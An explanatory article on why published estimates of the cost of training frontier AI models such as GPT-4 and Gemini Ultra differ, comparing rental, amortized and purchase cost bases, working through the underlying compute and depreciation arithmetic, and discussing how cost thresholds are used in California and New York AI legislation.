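# Why published estimates of the cost of training the same AI model disagree

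## What a training cost figure measures

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer spends to produce it, mostly on computing. For the largest models, this is tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers rarely publish the cost, so most available figures are outside estimates, and they vary widely. Published figures range from about $40 million to about $800 million for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, and from about $30 million to about $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "cost".

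### Who publishes the figures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold basic technical facts about several of their largest models, including how long training took, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders still estimate training costs, partly because cost determines who can build such models. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford.

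Many of the numbers in this field come from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps a public database of AI models. The database lists a cost for only 225 of its 3,731 models.

A steering committee of academic and industry experts leads the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). The 2024 and 2025 editions included training cost estimates made with Epoch AI from the prices of rented cloud computers. The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training cost. Three of the Cottier paper's six authors also have a Stanford affiliation. So when the AI Index and Epoch AI give different figures for the same model, the two overlapping teams probably used different methods.

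SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm that covers the chip and AI industry and earns money from a newsletter, data models and consulting. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published in July 2023, two of its analysts, Patel and Wong (2023), gave technical details of GPT-4 that they had gathered "from many sources". Most of the details were available only to paying subscribers, but they soon leaked, and the press repeated them, including the training cost, as in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked*. A news story and an analyst's report can therefore contain the same estimate, in which case they should not be counted as separate sources.

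Developers sometimes publish the number of chips and the duration of a run in a technical report. Their executives also mention total costs in interviews, but without the inputs needed to check them. In 2024, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of single runs costing close to a billion dollars.

### The units

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means giving the model text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjusting the parameters step by step so that its predictions improve. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers carry out many runs, including small experiments and large attempts that fail. The *final training run* is the run that produced the released model. It excludes the experiments, the failed runs and later fine-tuning, which is further training that shapes how the finished model behaves.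 Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers only the final training run in its compute figures, as do Cottier and colleagues in their main results.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, in a training run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's decimal-point format. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some rules for AI developers apply from 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, so governments also have a reason to want estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that a government that underestimates how many models will exceed its threshold may lack the staff to apply its rules.

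FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. The two are easy to mix up. The 2025 AI Index gives the training compute of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as 470 petaFLOP, but a footnote defines a petaFLOP as 10¹⁵ operations *per second*. Using that definition in the formulas below would give meaningless results.

An *accelerator*, or chip, is a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists peak speeds of 312 teraFLOP/s (312 × 10¹² operations per second) for Nvidia's A100 and 989 teraFLOP/s for its successor, the H100, both for numbers stored in 16 bits. At its peak speed, a single A100 would need about 50,000 years to perform the computation used to train Grok 4. Developers therefore run thousands of chips side by side, and estimators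 count in *chip-hours*, where one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Ten chips running for an hour make ten chip-hours.

No training run reaches peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Utilization*, or MFU (model FLOP utilization), is the share of peak speed that goes into training the model. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the model FLOP per second that a cluster achieves, divided by the combined peak FLOP per second of its chips. Operations that never affect the model do not count. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large runs typically reach 30–50%. Peak speed varies with the number format, so a utilization percentage means little without the peak used to calculate it. Epoch AI has a utilization percentage for only 63 of 3,731 models, and estimators assume a value for the rest.

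### From FLOP to dollars

Two identities lie behind nearly every published estimate. The first gives the chip-hours, and it has two forms:

> chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)
>
> chip-hours = chips × days × 24

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The second identity turns the result into money:

> cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour, plus whatever else the estimator counts

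Which form of the first identity an estimator uses depends on what has come out about the model. If the developer has disclosed the number of chips and the length of the run, multiplication is enough. If it has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, the estimator can count operations instead. Processing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six in all:

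> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, and 23.8 trillion tokens of initial training. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give a figure 21 times too high.

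The same report also contains an example of the other form. Reflection ran a later stage of training on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. The definition above excludes all of these hours from the final training run.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 72 billion parameters, all of them active, on 10 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 4.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips have a peak speed of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and the utilization is 40%, so each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The run therefore takes 3 million chip-hours. A journalist who learns that the developer used 5,000 chips for 25 days would get the same figure from 5,000 × 25 × 24. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $6 million.

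Real inputs rarely match this well. If the estimator had assumed 30% utilization, the first form would have given 4 million chip-hours and $8 million; at 50%, it would have given 2.4 million chip-hours and $4.8 million. The utilization also has to be an average over the whole run. If a fault stopped the cluster for two days, the second form includes those days, but the first omits them if the estimator used the utilization from a period when the cluster ran smoothly.

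Agreement between the two forms is informative only when their inputs are independent, and often they are not. Epoch AI derives many of its compute figures from hardware use. Its worked example is iGPT-L, an image model whose developer reported roughly 2,500 days of use on Nvidia's V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplies those chip-days by the chip's peak speed (125 teraFLOP/s) and an assumed utilization of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is a good estimate of compute, but dividing it by the same speed and utilization just returns the original 2,500 chip-days, so the match doesn't confirm either figure.

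### Disagreement as a ratio

A ratio describes the disagreement between two estimates better than a dollar gap does. If one estimator puts the invented run at $6 million and another at $12 million, they differ by a factor of 2, but the same $6 million gap between estimates of $100 million and $106 million would hardly count as a disagreement. Ratios also suit the wide range of training costs. The estimates in the 2025 AI Index run from $670 for the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most later language models share, to more than $190 million.

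Ratios also suit the arithmetic because both identities consist mainly of multiplication and division, so an error in one input changes the result in proportion. If the price per chip-hour used in an estimate is double the true price, the computing cost is doubled too, whatever the size of the model.

An *uncertainty factor* is the number by which one multiplies and divides an estimate to get its range. For example, a factor of 2 on an estimate of $40 million gives a range of $20 million to $80 million. The range extends further above the estimate than below it, which is appropriate because a range of plus or minus $40 million would include a cost of zero, and no training run is free.

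A range should also come with the probability that it contains the true value. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by the width of their 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, so the top of a "Speculative" interval is almost a thousand times the bottom. The grade describes the least certain of three quantities (training compute, parameters and training data size). The grades are coarse, since even a value that the developer reported directly gets a factor of 3. Epoch AI gives its compute estimate for GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative" because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the training duration.

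Uncertainty factors combine by multiplication only in the worst case. Say the chip-hours carry a factor of 2 and the price a factor of 1.5. If both errors reach their limits in the same direction, the cost is off by a factor of 3. Independent errors will often partly cancel, and the usual way to allow for this is to add the squares of the logarithms:

> combined factor = exp √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 2.2

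The shortcut assumes that the two errors are independent and that each is about as likely to be an overestimate as an underestimate by a given ratio. It also covers only measurement errors, and two accurate figures can still differ by a factor of 20 if they use different definitions of "cost".

Published figures differ mostly because of four choices. The first is the *cost basis*, the rule for turning chip use into dollars. An estimator can count the rent for the chip-hours (rental cost), the value the hardware loses during the run (amortized cost), or the full price of the chips, servers and network (purchase cost). The second is the number of chip-hours, which varies because estimators start from different reports or guesses about compute, utilization, chips and days. The third is the price of a chip-hour, which depends on the provider, the date and the contract terms. The fourth is *scope*,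 or what the figure counts. It may cover only the final training run, or also include all development compute, staff, data and even company-wide research.

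## Published figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The published costs for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra come from only three independent sources: a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, a report from SemiAnalysis, and calculations by Epoch AI, some of which Stanford HAI published in the AI Index.

### GPT-4

The only figure from inside OpenAI is a lower bound. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said it had cost more. He did not specify a cost basis or scope, and he may have been including more than the final training run.

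Three months later Patel and Wong put the cost at about $63 million, using an assumed rental price per chip-hour. The number became public through the leak that The Decoder reported. In the free part of the article, Patel and Wong call training costs "irrelevant" for companies of this size and argue that running a model for its users costs several times as much as training it.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives a rental cost of $78,352,034 for GPT-4, though the method is not precise enough to justify eight digits. Epoch AI's researchers multiplied estimated hardware hours by prices from archived cloud catalogs. According to the appendix, developers who bought their hardware may have paid a different amount. Of the 138 large models that met the selection criteria, only 48 had enough public information for an estimate. The 2025 edition gives a figure of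 $79 million for GPT-4.

Cottier and colleagues published three figures for GPT-4 in one paper. The amortized cost of the final training run, including electricity, is $40 million. The hardware for that run cost $800 million to buy. They put the amortized hardware cost of the model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts but not staff, at $90 million. Their 90% intervals are for each method in general, not for GPT-4 specifically. For models trained on GPUs, the interval for amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, and the interval for purchase cost runs from 0.5 to 2 times. The table applies these multiples to GPT-4.

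| Publisher | Date | Figure | Cost basis | Scope | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, in TechSpot | April 2023 | more than $100M | not stated | not stated | none |
| Patel and Wong | July 2023 | about $63M | rental | final training run | none reported |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | April 2024 | $78M | rental | final training run | none |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | $40M | amortized, with electricity | final training run | $12M–$160M |
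| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | $90M | amortized, hardware only | all development compute | error bars on a chart |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | $800M | purchase | hardware for the final training run | $400M–$1.6B |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2025 | $79M | rental | final training run | none |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest, and both come from the same paper. Figures from different publishers differ far less when they use the same cost basis. The rental estimates range from $63 million to $79 million, a factor of about 1.25.

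All of the rental estimates are below Altman's minimum. The 2024 AI Index prints his remark and its own $78 million estimate on the same page without commenting on the difference. Both figures can be right if Altman was counting something other than the rent for the final run.

### Gemini Ultra

Meyer (2024) noted in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that OpenAI and Google do not disclose the precise costs of models like GPT-4 and Gemini. Altman gave a minimum for GPT-4, but Google has given no figure for Gemini Ultra to compare with the outside estimates.

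| Publisher | Date | Figure | Cost basis | Scope | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | April 2024 | $191M | rental | final training run | none |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | $30M | amortized, with electricity | final training run | $6M–$150M |
| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | 2025 | $192M | rental | final training run | none |

The $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra has a range of 0.2 to 5 times that figure, which is wider than the range for GPT-4's amortized cost. The range is wider because Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, which it does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips cost. The paper also plots a purchase cost for Gemini Ultra on a chart but does not print the value.

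Whether GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra cost more to train depends on the cost basis. By rental cost, Gemini Ultra was about 2.4 times as expensive as GPT-4. By amortized cost, Gemini Ultra was a quarter cheaper, so Cottier and colleagues list GPT-4 as the most expensive publicly announced run up to that time. The AI Index and Epoch AI therefore rank the two models in opposite order, although Epoch AI's researchers calculated both sets of figures.

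For GPT-4, the rental cost is about twice the amortized cost, which matches the average ratio Cottier and colleagues found across models. For Gemini Ultra, the ratio is more than 6. In the amortized figure, they value a TPU at about $5,000, its estimated cost to Google, whereas the rental figure uses Google's cloud prices.

### Shared inputs

The AI Index and the Cottier paper are close to being one source. Stanford HAI credits Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, who are also the paper's first two authors, with leading the cost research for the 2024 edition. The AI Index funded the paper with a grant. The paper's cloud estimates had already appeared in the 2024 edition, and the 2025 edition refers readers to the paper for its method.

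The rental and amortized figures also share their most uncertain input, the number of chip-hours. Only the price per chip-hour differs.

If GPT-4's final training run took 50% more chip-hours than Epoch AI assumed, the rental cost would rise from $78 million to $117 million and the amortized cost from $40 million to $60 million. The ratio between them would stay the same, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Cottier and colleagues present the similar growth rates of the two series only as evidence that the trend is robust to how they price a chip-hour, and they call public cloud prices less reliable for individual models.

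It is less clear whether Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 also depend on the SemiAnalysis leak. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 contains no hardware details, so any chip count must come from another source. Epoch AI's compute estimate relies on secondhand reports, but the Cottier paper does not name a source for the chip count.

The paper does contain enough to work backwards from the purchase cost. It lists a 2020 price of $15,000 for an A100, the chip in the leaked account. It multiplies chip prices by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by about 1.23 to cover the network between servers. The $800 million then implies:

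> $800 million ÷ ($15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23) ≈ 26,000 chips

Converting the 2020 price to 2023 dollars first, as the paper's charts suggest, lowers the result to about 22,000, compared with the leaked count of about 25,000. The numbers are close enough that they probably share an origin, though Epoch AI could have reached a similar number another way.

The same leaked chip count is also compatible with a much lower purchase cost. At $15,000 each, 25,000 chips cost $375 million. If chips make up 70% of the price of the whole cluster, rather than about half as the multipliers above imply, the cluster costs roughly $540 million. Purchase estimates of $500 million and $800 million for GPT-4 can therefore assume the same number of chips.

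If the chip-hours do have a common origin, the closeness of $63 million and $78 million is weak evidence that either is right. Most of the possible error is in an input that the two estimates share, and averaging them does not reduce it. Cottier and colleagues consider training chip-hours accurate to within a factor of 3. Suppose that each rental estimate also has a price error of its own, with a factor of 1.5. Adding the squares of the logarithms, as before, gives a single estimate an uncertainty factor of

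> exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 3.2

Averaging two such estimates halves the price term under the root, but the chip-hours term stays whole:

> exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² ÷ 2) ≈ 3.1

The second estimate added almost nothing. If the two estimators had found the chip-hours independently, both terms would have halved and the factor would have dropped to about 2.3.

For GPT-4, Altman's figure is the only one that surely does not depend on outsiders' guesses about chips, but he gave no basis or scope for it, so it cannot be used to confirm or refute the others. Gemini Ultra has no comparable figure. All three of its figures come from Epoch AI's calculations, and they differ sixfold because the same researchers priced the same training run in two ways.

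### Revisions between editions of the AI Index

Stanford HAI adjusts its cost figures for inflation and revises them between editions, so a citation needs the year of the edition as well as the publisher. The largest known change came after Stanford HAI began working with Epoch AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) estimates that PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost $8 million to train. A year later, the estimate for the same training run was $12.4 million, 55% higher.

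The changes from 2024 to 2025 are mostly smaller:

| Model | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $930 | $670 |
| GPT-3 | $4,324,883 | $4M |
| PaLM | $12,389,056 | $12M |
| Llama 2 70B | $3,931,897 | $3M |
| GPT-4 | $78,352,034 | $79M |
| Gemini Ultra | $191,400,000 | $192M |

For GPT-3 and PaLM, the 2025 edition may only have dropped digits. Meta's Llama 2 70B is harder to judge. If its $3 million figure was rounded in the ordinary way, the estimate was below $3.5 million, a reduction of at least 11%. But the chart's makers may have dropped every digit after the first, in which case the estimate may not have changed.

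The cost estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra rose very little. Inflation does not explain the increases well, because it would have raised the estimates by more than that. US prices rose by about 3% from 2023 to 2024, which would have taken GPT-4 to about $81 million and Gemini Ultra to about $197 million.

The Transformer's estimate fell by 28%. Adjusting for rising prices cannot lower a figure, so the revised estimate must have used a different rental price, a different number of chip-hours, or both. Stanford HAI says only that it worked with Epoch AI to "update and refine" the estimates. The $260 revision is small, but 28% of Gemini Ultra's figure would be more than $50 million.

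The 2025 figures may be the last in the series. Besides the missing section in the research chapter, the 15 main takeaways of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) include no dollar cost of training a model. The 2025 edition had already warned that companies were disclosing less about training and that costs were becoming harder to estimate.

### Changes in republication

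Writers who repeat a figure often drop the words that qualify it, such as Altman's "more than". Within days of the MIT event, Fortune (2023) wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million". The magazine may have taken this figure from the earlier speculation rather than from Altman's answer, but it gave readers a point estimate just after OpenAI's chief executive had called the number too low. A year later Meyer, also writing for Fortune, kept the "more than" and described the remark as vague.

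TechSpot, Meyer's article, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index all repeat Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost over $100 million, so they are not four independent estimates. The 2024 AI Index links to a Wired report for the figure.

RTInsights' *Stanford’s 2024 AI Index Report Highlights Key Trends* (2024) summarizes the 2024 AI Index and puts the cost of models like GPT-4 and Gemini at over $100 million. That matches the Index's estimate for Gemini Ultra, but the Index estimates $78 million for GPT-4. The higher GPT-4 figure may be Altman's, which the Index quotes on the same page. Anyone who then cites the Index for a GPT-4 cost of over $100 million is attributing to Stanford HAI a number that it only quoted.

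Stanford HAI has also described its own figures imprecisely. Its web summary of the 2024 edition introduces the numbers as estimates but then calls $191 million the "price tag" of Google Gemini, which suggests that Google paid that sum. The figure is an estimate of what a cloud customer would have paid to rent the same hardware, and it applies only to Ultra, the largest model in the Gemini family.

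The inputs to an estimate can also be wrong. Meyer writes that GPT-3 has 175 million parameters, but it has 175 billion. Using the smaller number in the formula for training compute would give a result a thousand times too low.

Warnings about uncertainty are easy to lose because they are usually separate from the numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), an earlier study of models up to 2022, opens by cautioning that true costs "could be several times larger or smaller". The AI Index charts built on Epoch AI's later estimates have no error bars, so a journalist who copies the $78 million figure from one of them has no range to report.

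The Gemini Ultra figures of $30 million and $191 million measure different things, amortized cost and rental cost, so they could both be exactly right. Combining them as "between $30 million and $191 million" is also misleading, because it suggests an uncertainty range with the true cost somewhere in the middle. Cottier and colleagues give a range of $6 million to $150 million for the amortized cost alone, so the rental figure can fall outside that range without contradicting it.

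## Rental, amortized and purchase cost of the same training run

A single set of inputs for GPT-4 is enough to reproduce the $800 million, $40 million and $78 million figures from Epoch AI's researchers. The leaked account describes about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. The middle of that range gives

> 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57 million chip-hours

Both inputs are uncertain, but holding them fixed shows how much of the disagreement comes from the cost basis alone.

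### Purchase cost

The purchase cost is the A100's 2020 price multiplied by 1.66 for the server and 1.23 for the network. Cottier and colleagues got 1.66 by dividing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server by the price of eight separate A100s. They got 1.23 by dividing 1 by 0.81, because they assume, based on a reference design for H100 clusters, that the network accounts for 19% of the total cost.

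> $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip
>
> $30,600 × 25,000 ≈ $770 million

The published figure of $800 million is the same number rounded to one significant digit. It excludes the cost of the data center building and any loan interest.

The purchase cost also relies on the earliest A100 price the researchers could find, although the hardware probably arrived later. *Microsoft supercomputers*, Lockwood's collection of the company's public statements about its AI machines, quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, describing the system behind GPT-4 as one "that we delivered in 2022". Cottier and colleagues list a 2022 price of $12,500 for the A100, which lowers the purchase cost to about $640 million.

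Microsoft, not OpenAI, paid for the machine. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in March 2023 that Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, would not give a specific cost but said it was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. His remark is compatible with both $640 million and $770 million.

### Amortized cost

The cluster still has value when the run ends, so the amortized cost depends on how fast that value falls. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value mainly because newer chips do more computation per dollar. They take the rate of improvement as r = 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of 10) a year. At that rate, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, and an existing chip loses about 28% of its value each year.

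The calculation has two steps:

> value at start = purchase cost per chip ÷ exp(age in years × r × ln 10)
>
> amortized cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts them to chip-years, so GPT-4's 57 million chip-hours are about 6,507 chip-years. Multiplying by ln 10, about 2.303, converts orders of magnitude per year into a continuous rate, here 0.322 a year.

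Cottier and colleagues assume that buyers receive a GPU 90 days after its release, which for the A100 means August 2020. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a 95-day run began in May 2022, when the chips were about 1.75 years old by this assumption.

> $30,600 ÷ exp(1.75 × 0.322) ≈ $17,400 per chip
>
> $17,400 × 6,507 × 0.322 ≈ $36.5 million

The second step is approximate because it applies the same daily loss throughout the run. The exact exponential version gives a loss of 8% over 95 days, or about $35 million. The researchers prefer the approximation because they can estimate chip-hours more often than they can estimate the number of chips and days separately.

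They then add electricity. They estimate that GPUs in training draw 75% of their maximum rated power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add 10% in the data centers of the largest companies. With about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, and $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the bill is

> 57 million hours × 0.8 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 ≈ $3 million

The total is $39.5 million, which matches the published $40 million.

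Changing the depreciation rate, r, makes little difference to the cost estimates, even though it looks like the weakest input. With faster depreciation, the chips lose a larger share of their value during the run, but they are worth less when it starts. Lowering r to 0.10 reduced the paper's cost estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. For chips that are 1.75 years old, the two effects balance when r is about 0.25, where the hardware part of GPT-4's cost reaches its maximum of about $42 million.

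That ceiling depends on the chips' age, and Scott's remark suggests that they were much newer. If Microsoft took delivery in 2022, they were at most about four months old when training began. Brand-new chips bought at the 2022 price give an amortized cost of

> $25,500 × 6,507 × 0.322 + $3 million ≈ $57 million

If the chips arrived in January 2022 instead, the estimate is about $51 million. Cottier and colleagues checked whether the purchase date matters, but only for gaps of up to 180 days between a chip's release and its purchase. A gap of a year and a half is well outside that range, so $40 million is probably too low by the paper's own method.

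When the chips are new, the two effects of the depreciation rate no longer cancel, so the cost is nearly proportional to the rate. Market prices suggest that A100s lost value more slowly than they do in the formula. In early 2026, the hardware-market blog Hashrate Index put used A100s at roughly $7,800 to $18,900, depending on version and condition. A fall from $12,500 to $7,800 in a little under four years is a loss of about 12% a year. At that rate, GPT-4's amortized cost would be only about $24 million.

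A dealer's price for a few refurbished chips is weak evidence of what 25,000 of them would fetch. Lockwood reports that 19,200 A100s from a decommissioned Microsoft supercomputer appeared on eBay in October 2026, and sales of that size can push the price down. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that when supply exceeds demand, resale prices fall until people who could never have afforded new hardware can buy, rather than declining smoothly. Its example is the used Tesla market, where values "cratered" by 25–30% per year after the company cut its new-car prices. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI chips lose value at about the same rate in an ordinary year.

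### Rental cost

Dividing the 2024 AI Index figure by the same chip-hours gives the rental price it implies:

> $78 million ÷ 57 million ≈ $1.37 per chip-hour

This is only a plausibility check, since the price was derived from the total it is used to check. Cottier and colleagues chose a price by matching each model with its developer's most likely cloud provider (Microsoft for OpenAI), and they normally used the rate for a three-year commitment. Cloud providers had quoted them prices well below the public list, and they judged the three-year rate closest to what a developer would pay on average, even for a shorter commitment.

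The amortized cost of $39.5 million works out at $0.69 per chip-hour, about half the rental price. The rental price also has to cover the cloud provider's buildings, staff, maintenance, interest and profit. Electricity and networking do not explain the difference, because the amortized figure includes both and so do cloud prices, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues note in their summary *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024).

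The size of these extra costs is easier to see over a whole contract. A customer who rents one chip at $1.37 an hour for three years pays

> $1.37 × 8,760 × 3 ≈ $36,000

If the hardware was new and cost $30,600, it loses about $19,000 of its value in that time according to the depreciation formula. It also uses about $1,400 of electricity. The other $15,600 of the rental price covers the provider's remaining costs and profit, and the provider still owns hardware worth over $11,000 at the end.

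Idle time widens the gap further. The amortized formula spreads a year's loss of value over all 8,760 hours, so the share assigned to idle hours isn't counted in any model's cost. A provider has to recover that share from the hours it sells. If a cluster is busy 80% of the time, spreading the whole loss over only the busy hours adds 25% to the cost of each, which would raise the hardware part of GPT-4's amortized cost from $36.5 million to about $46 million.

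Rental prices include a profit margin that a developer doesn't pay if it owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues therefore expect rental prices to overstate what most frontier models cost, and they recommend the amortized method wherever the data allow it. OpenAI's case in 2022 is less clear because it used a machine owned by Microsoft, which was also its investor. Microsoft could have charged it well below or above the market rate.

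### The use of each figure

| Cost basis | GPT-4 | Per chip-hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $770M | not applicable | capital needed to own a cluster that can do the run |
| Amortized | $40M | $0.69 | resources that the run used up |
| Rental | $78M | $1.37 | market value of the computing |

Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized cost for studying the long-term economics of training and deploying models, and purchase cost for studying barriers to entry and financial risk. A company deciding whether to train another model on a cluster it already owns should look at amortized cost plus whatever it could earn by using the chips for something else. If it could rent them out, the lost income brings the total closer to the rental cost. An investor in a new company with no chips needs to know the purchase cost.

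Chip-hours are enough to calculate the rental cost, but the purchase cost depends on the number of chips. A run of 57 million chip-hours could use 25,000 chips for 95 days or 50,000 chips for 47.5 days. The rental cost is $78 million either way, but using 50,000 chips doubles the purchase cost to about $1.5 billion. If OpenAI had kept the same 25,000 chips running for twice as long, the rental cost would have doubled and the purchase cost would have stayed the same.

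For this reason, there is no standard ratio between purchase cost and amortized cost. GPT-4's hardware cost about 21 times as much to buy as it lost in value during the run. A 33-day run, roughly the median length in the paper's dataset, would have a ratio of about 60 on the same chips.

### Counting the whole purchase

The cost of a model can also be defined as what a company has to spend to create it, including the full price of the hardware and up to a year of operating costs. By this definition, GPT-4 cost about half a billion dollars, of which roughly 80% was hardware, 18% staff and 2% power. Leaked projections of OpenAI's spending in 2022 give a similar total, with $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff.

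The argument for this definition is that nobody could have rented 25,000 A100s for just 95 days at the price used in the rental estimates. That price requires a commitment of several years, so the customer keeps paying long after the run ends. The contract covers most of the hardware's useful life, which makes it more like a financed purchase than a short rental. The three-year sum above supports this comparison, since it comes to $36,000 per chip, more than the $30,600 it costs to buy the hardware. For 25,000 chips the commitment is about $900 million, so a newcomer with $78 million could not have signed the contract that the $78 million estimate takes its price from.

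The main objection to this definition is that it attributes the cost of everything the hardware does to one model. Hardware makes up about $400 million of the estimate, nearly seven times the roughly $60 million it would cost to rent the chips for the final run. If all of that hardware cost belongs to GPT-4, about six-sevenths of the model's computing went to something other than the final run. Experiments are unlikely to account for that much, because Cottier and colleagues estimate total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

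Dividing the hardware cost according to how long the hardware spends on each use gives a much lower number. Suppose a developer pays $375 million for 25,000 A100s and uses them for 18 months: six for experiments, three for the final run and nine for serving users. The experiments and final run together account for half of the price, about $188 million. The final run alone accounts for $62.5 million, close to Patel and Wong's rental estimate.

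Microsoft shared the machine. The story with Guthrie's remark, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Strung Together Tens of Thousands of Chips in a Pricey Supercomputer*, says the company was using the system it built for OpenAI to train and run its own models, including the Bing chatbot, and selling other customers access to it. SemiAnalysis believes that Microsoft's cluster in Iowa holds about 25,000 A100s and says GPT-3.5 was trained there. Lockwood thinks the chips on eBay may have come from Iowa too. If the Iowa cluster was GPT-4's machine and ran from May 2022 until October 2026, the 95-day run took up about 6% of its life. That share of the $640 million purchase price is about $38 million, close to the published amortized cost.

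Another reason to count the full purchase price is that a developer has to commit the money before it knows what the chips will be worth later. Their resale value depends partly on whether large AI models make money. If the models are unprofitable, demand for used chips will collapse just when the developer wants to sell. If they are profitable, the chips may keep or even gain value, and the eventual cost will be lower than expected. A company deciding whether to build a cluster is therefore risking an amount closer to the purchase price than to one run's depreciation.

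Practical obstacles also make the money harder to recover. A developer may find a fault after the run and have to repeat part of it. If it has sold its chips, it may not be able to buy new ones when it wants to train again. Users are unlikely to need the whole cluster the day after training ends, and their demand varies from hour to hour. These obstacles make the real cost of a run higher than the depreciation formula's estimate, though not seven times the rental cost.

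The half-billion figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the money a company had to commit to train GPT-4 in 2022, but a poor estimate of what GPT-4 itself cost, because the same hardware later served other models and customers. Anyone who quotes it next to the $78 million from the AI Index should say that it includes staff costs and hardware with years of use left.

### Cost thresholds in law

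Legislators who want a law to apply only to expensive models also have to choose a cost basis. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, originally used compute and capability to define which models it covered. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* describes the amendment that added a cost threshold. In the version that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

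The dollar test was meant to exclude models from small companies, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq about New York's RAISE Act, which drew on the vetoed bill.

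The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines "compute cost" as the cost of the computing in the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training starts. The developer must assess this cost reasonably. The bill defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It also covers models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, if their compute cost exceeds $5 million.

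Both states thus chose rental cost, which is the same for owners and renters of the hardware for a given run and uses prices that outsiders can look up. Gemini Ultra's amortized cost of $30 million, low because Google's in-house chips are cheap, would have put it far below the threshold, while its rental cost of $191 million is far above it.

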